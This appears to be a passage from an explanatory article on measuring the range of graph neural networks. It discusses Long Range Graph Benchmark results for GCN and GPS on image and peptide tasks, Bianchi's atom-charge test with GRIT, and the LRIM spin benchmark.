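On artificial tasks with a known range, both versions approached the true value as deeper networks learned the task better. For the second version, Bamberger and colleagues used the smooth activation function GELU so that the Hessian would not vanish. They then examined the Long Range Graph Benchmark, whose creators had argued from the graphs' size and knowledge of the subject that the tasks need distant information. One task is to classify image regions, and two others are to predict the function and the structure of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. *Probing Graph Neural Network Activation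 Patterns Through Graph Topology* (2026) gives the reasoning for peptides: atoms many bonds apart can be close together in space, and a peptide's function often depends on its overall shape.

The table compares GCN with GPS, a network that adds attention between all nodes. All values are in edges.

| | Image regions | Peptide function |
|---|---|---|
| Range of GCN | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Range of GPS | 9.2 | 19.1 |
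| Average distance between nodes | 10.7 | 20.9 |

For image regions, architectures with a longer range did better and GPS did best, as expected if the task needs distant information. For both peptide tasks, GPS and a pure attention network did worst, while networks with a range of about one edge did well. Bamberger and colleagues conclude that the peptide tasks may be much more local than people had assumed.

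These benchmark results, however, come from first derivatives. Bamberger and colleagues left out the Hessian version, partly because it would have taken too much computation, and they measured the derivatives of each node's features just before the readout. The networks have more nonlinear layers after the readout, which can couple distant atoms even if each atom's features depend only on its neighbours. A range of one edge therefore doesn't show that the prediction is separable in distant atoms. We don't yet know whether the coupling scores on these tasks match what the tasks were thought to need.

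Results from newer networks also make performance on peptide function harder to interpret. Blayney and colleagues' gLSTM, which collects information from increasingly distant nodes, reached an average precision of 0.725 on this task, compared with 0.686 for GCN, but did slightly worse than GCN on peptide structure. Bamberger and colleagues suspect that earlier gains of this kind came from how the networks pass information on rather than how far they pass it.

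Bianchi tests more directly whether networks use distant information, on a task where they predict the electric charge of each atom. He found pairs of atoms in different molecules whose surroundings looked identical to the networks within two, three or four bonds. Each network had to pick the atom with the larger charge, once from the complete molecules and once from the identical surroundings alone. GRIT, an attention network, was right 69 percent of the time with the complete molecules and 50 percent, the level of chance, with only the surroundings. The difference shows that distant atoms improved GRIT's predictions, whereas a long range would show only that distant atoms affected the predictions.

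*Spectral Limits of Polynomial Graph Filters on the Long-Range Ising Model Benchmark* (2026) analyses LRIM, a newer benchmark that would allow a direct check of coupling scores. Its nodes are magnetic spins on a grid, and the networks predict their interaction energies. In such a model, the energy is a sum of products of two spins, each weighted by a strength that falls as a power of the distance between them. The true coupling score is therefore known for every pair, at any distance.
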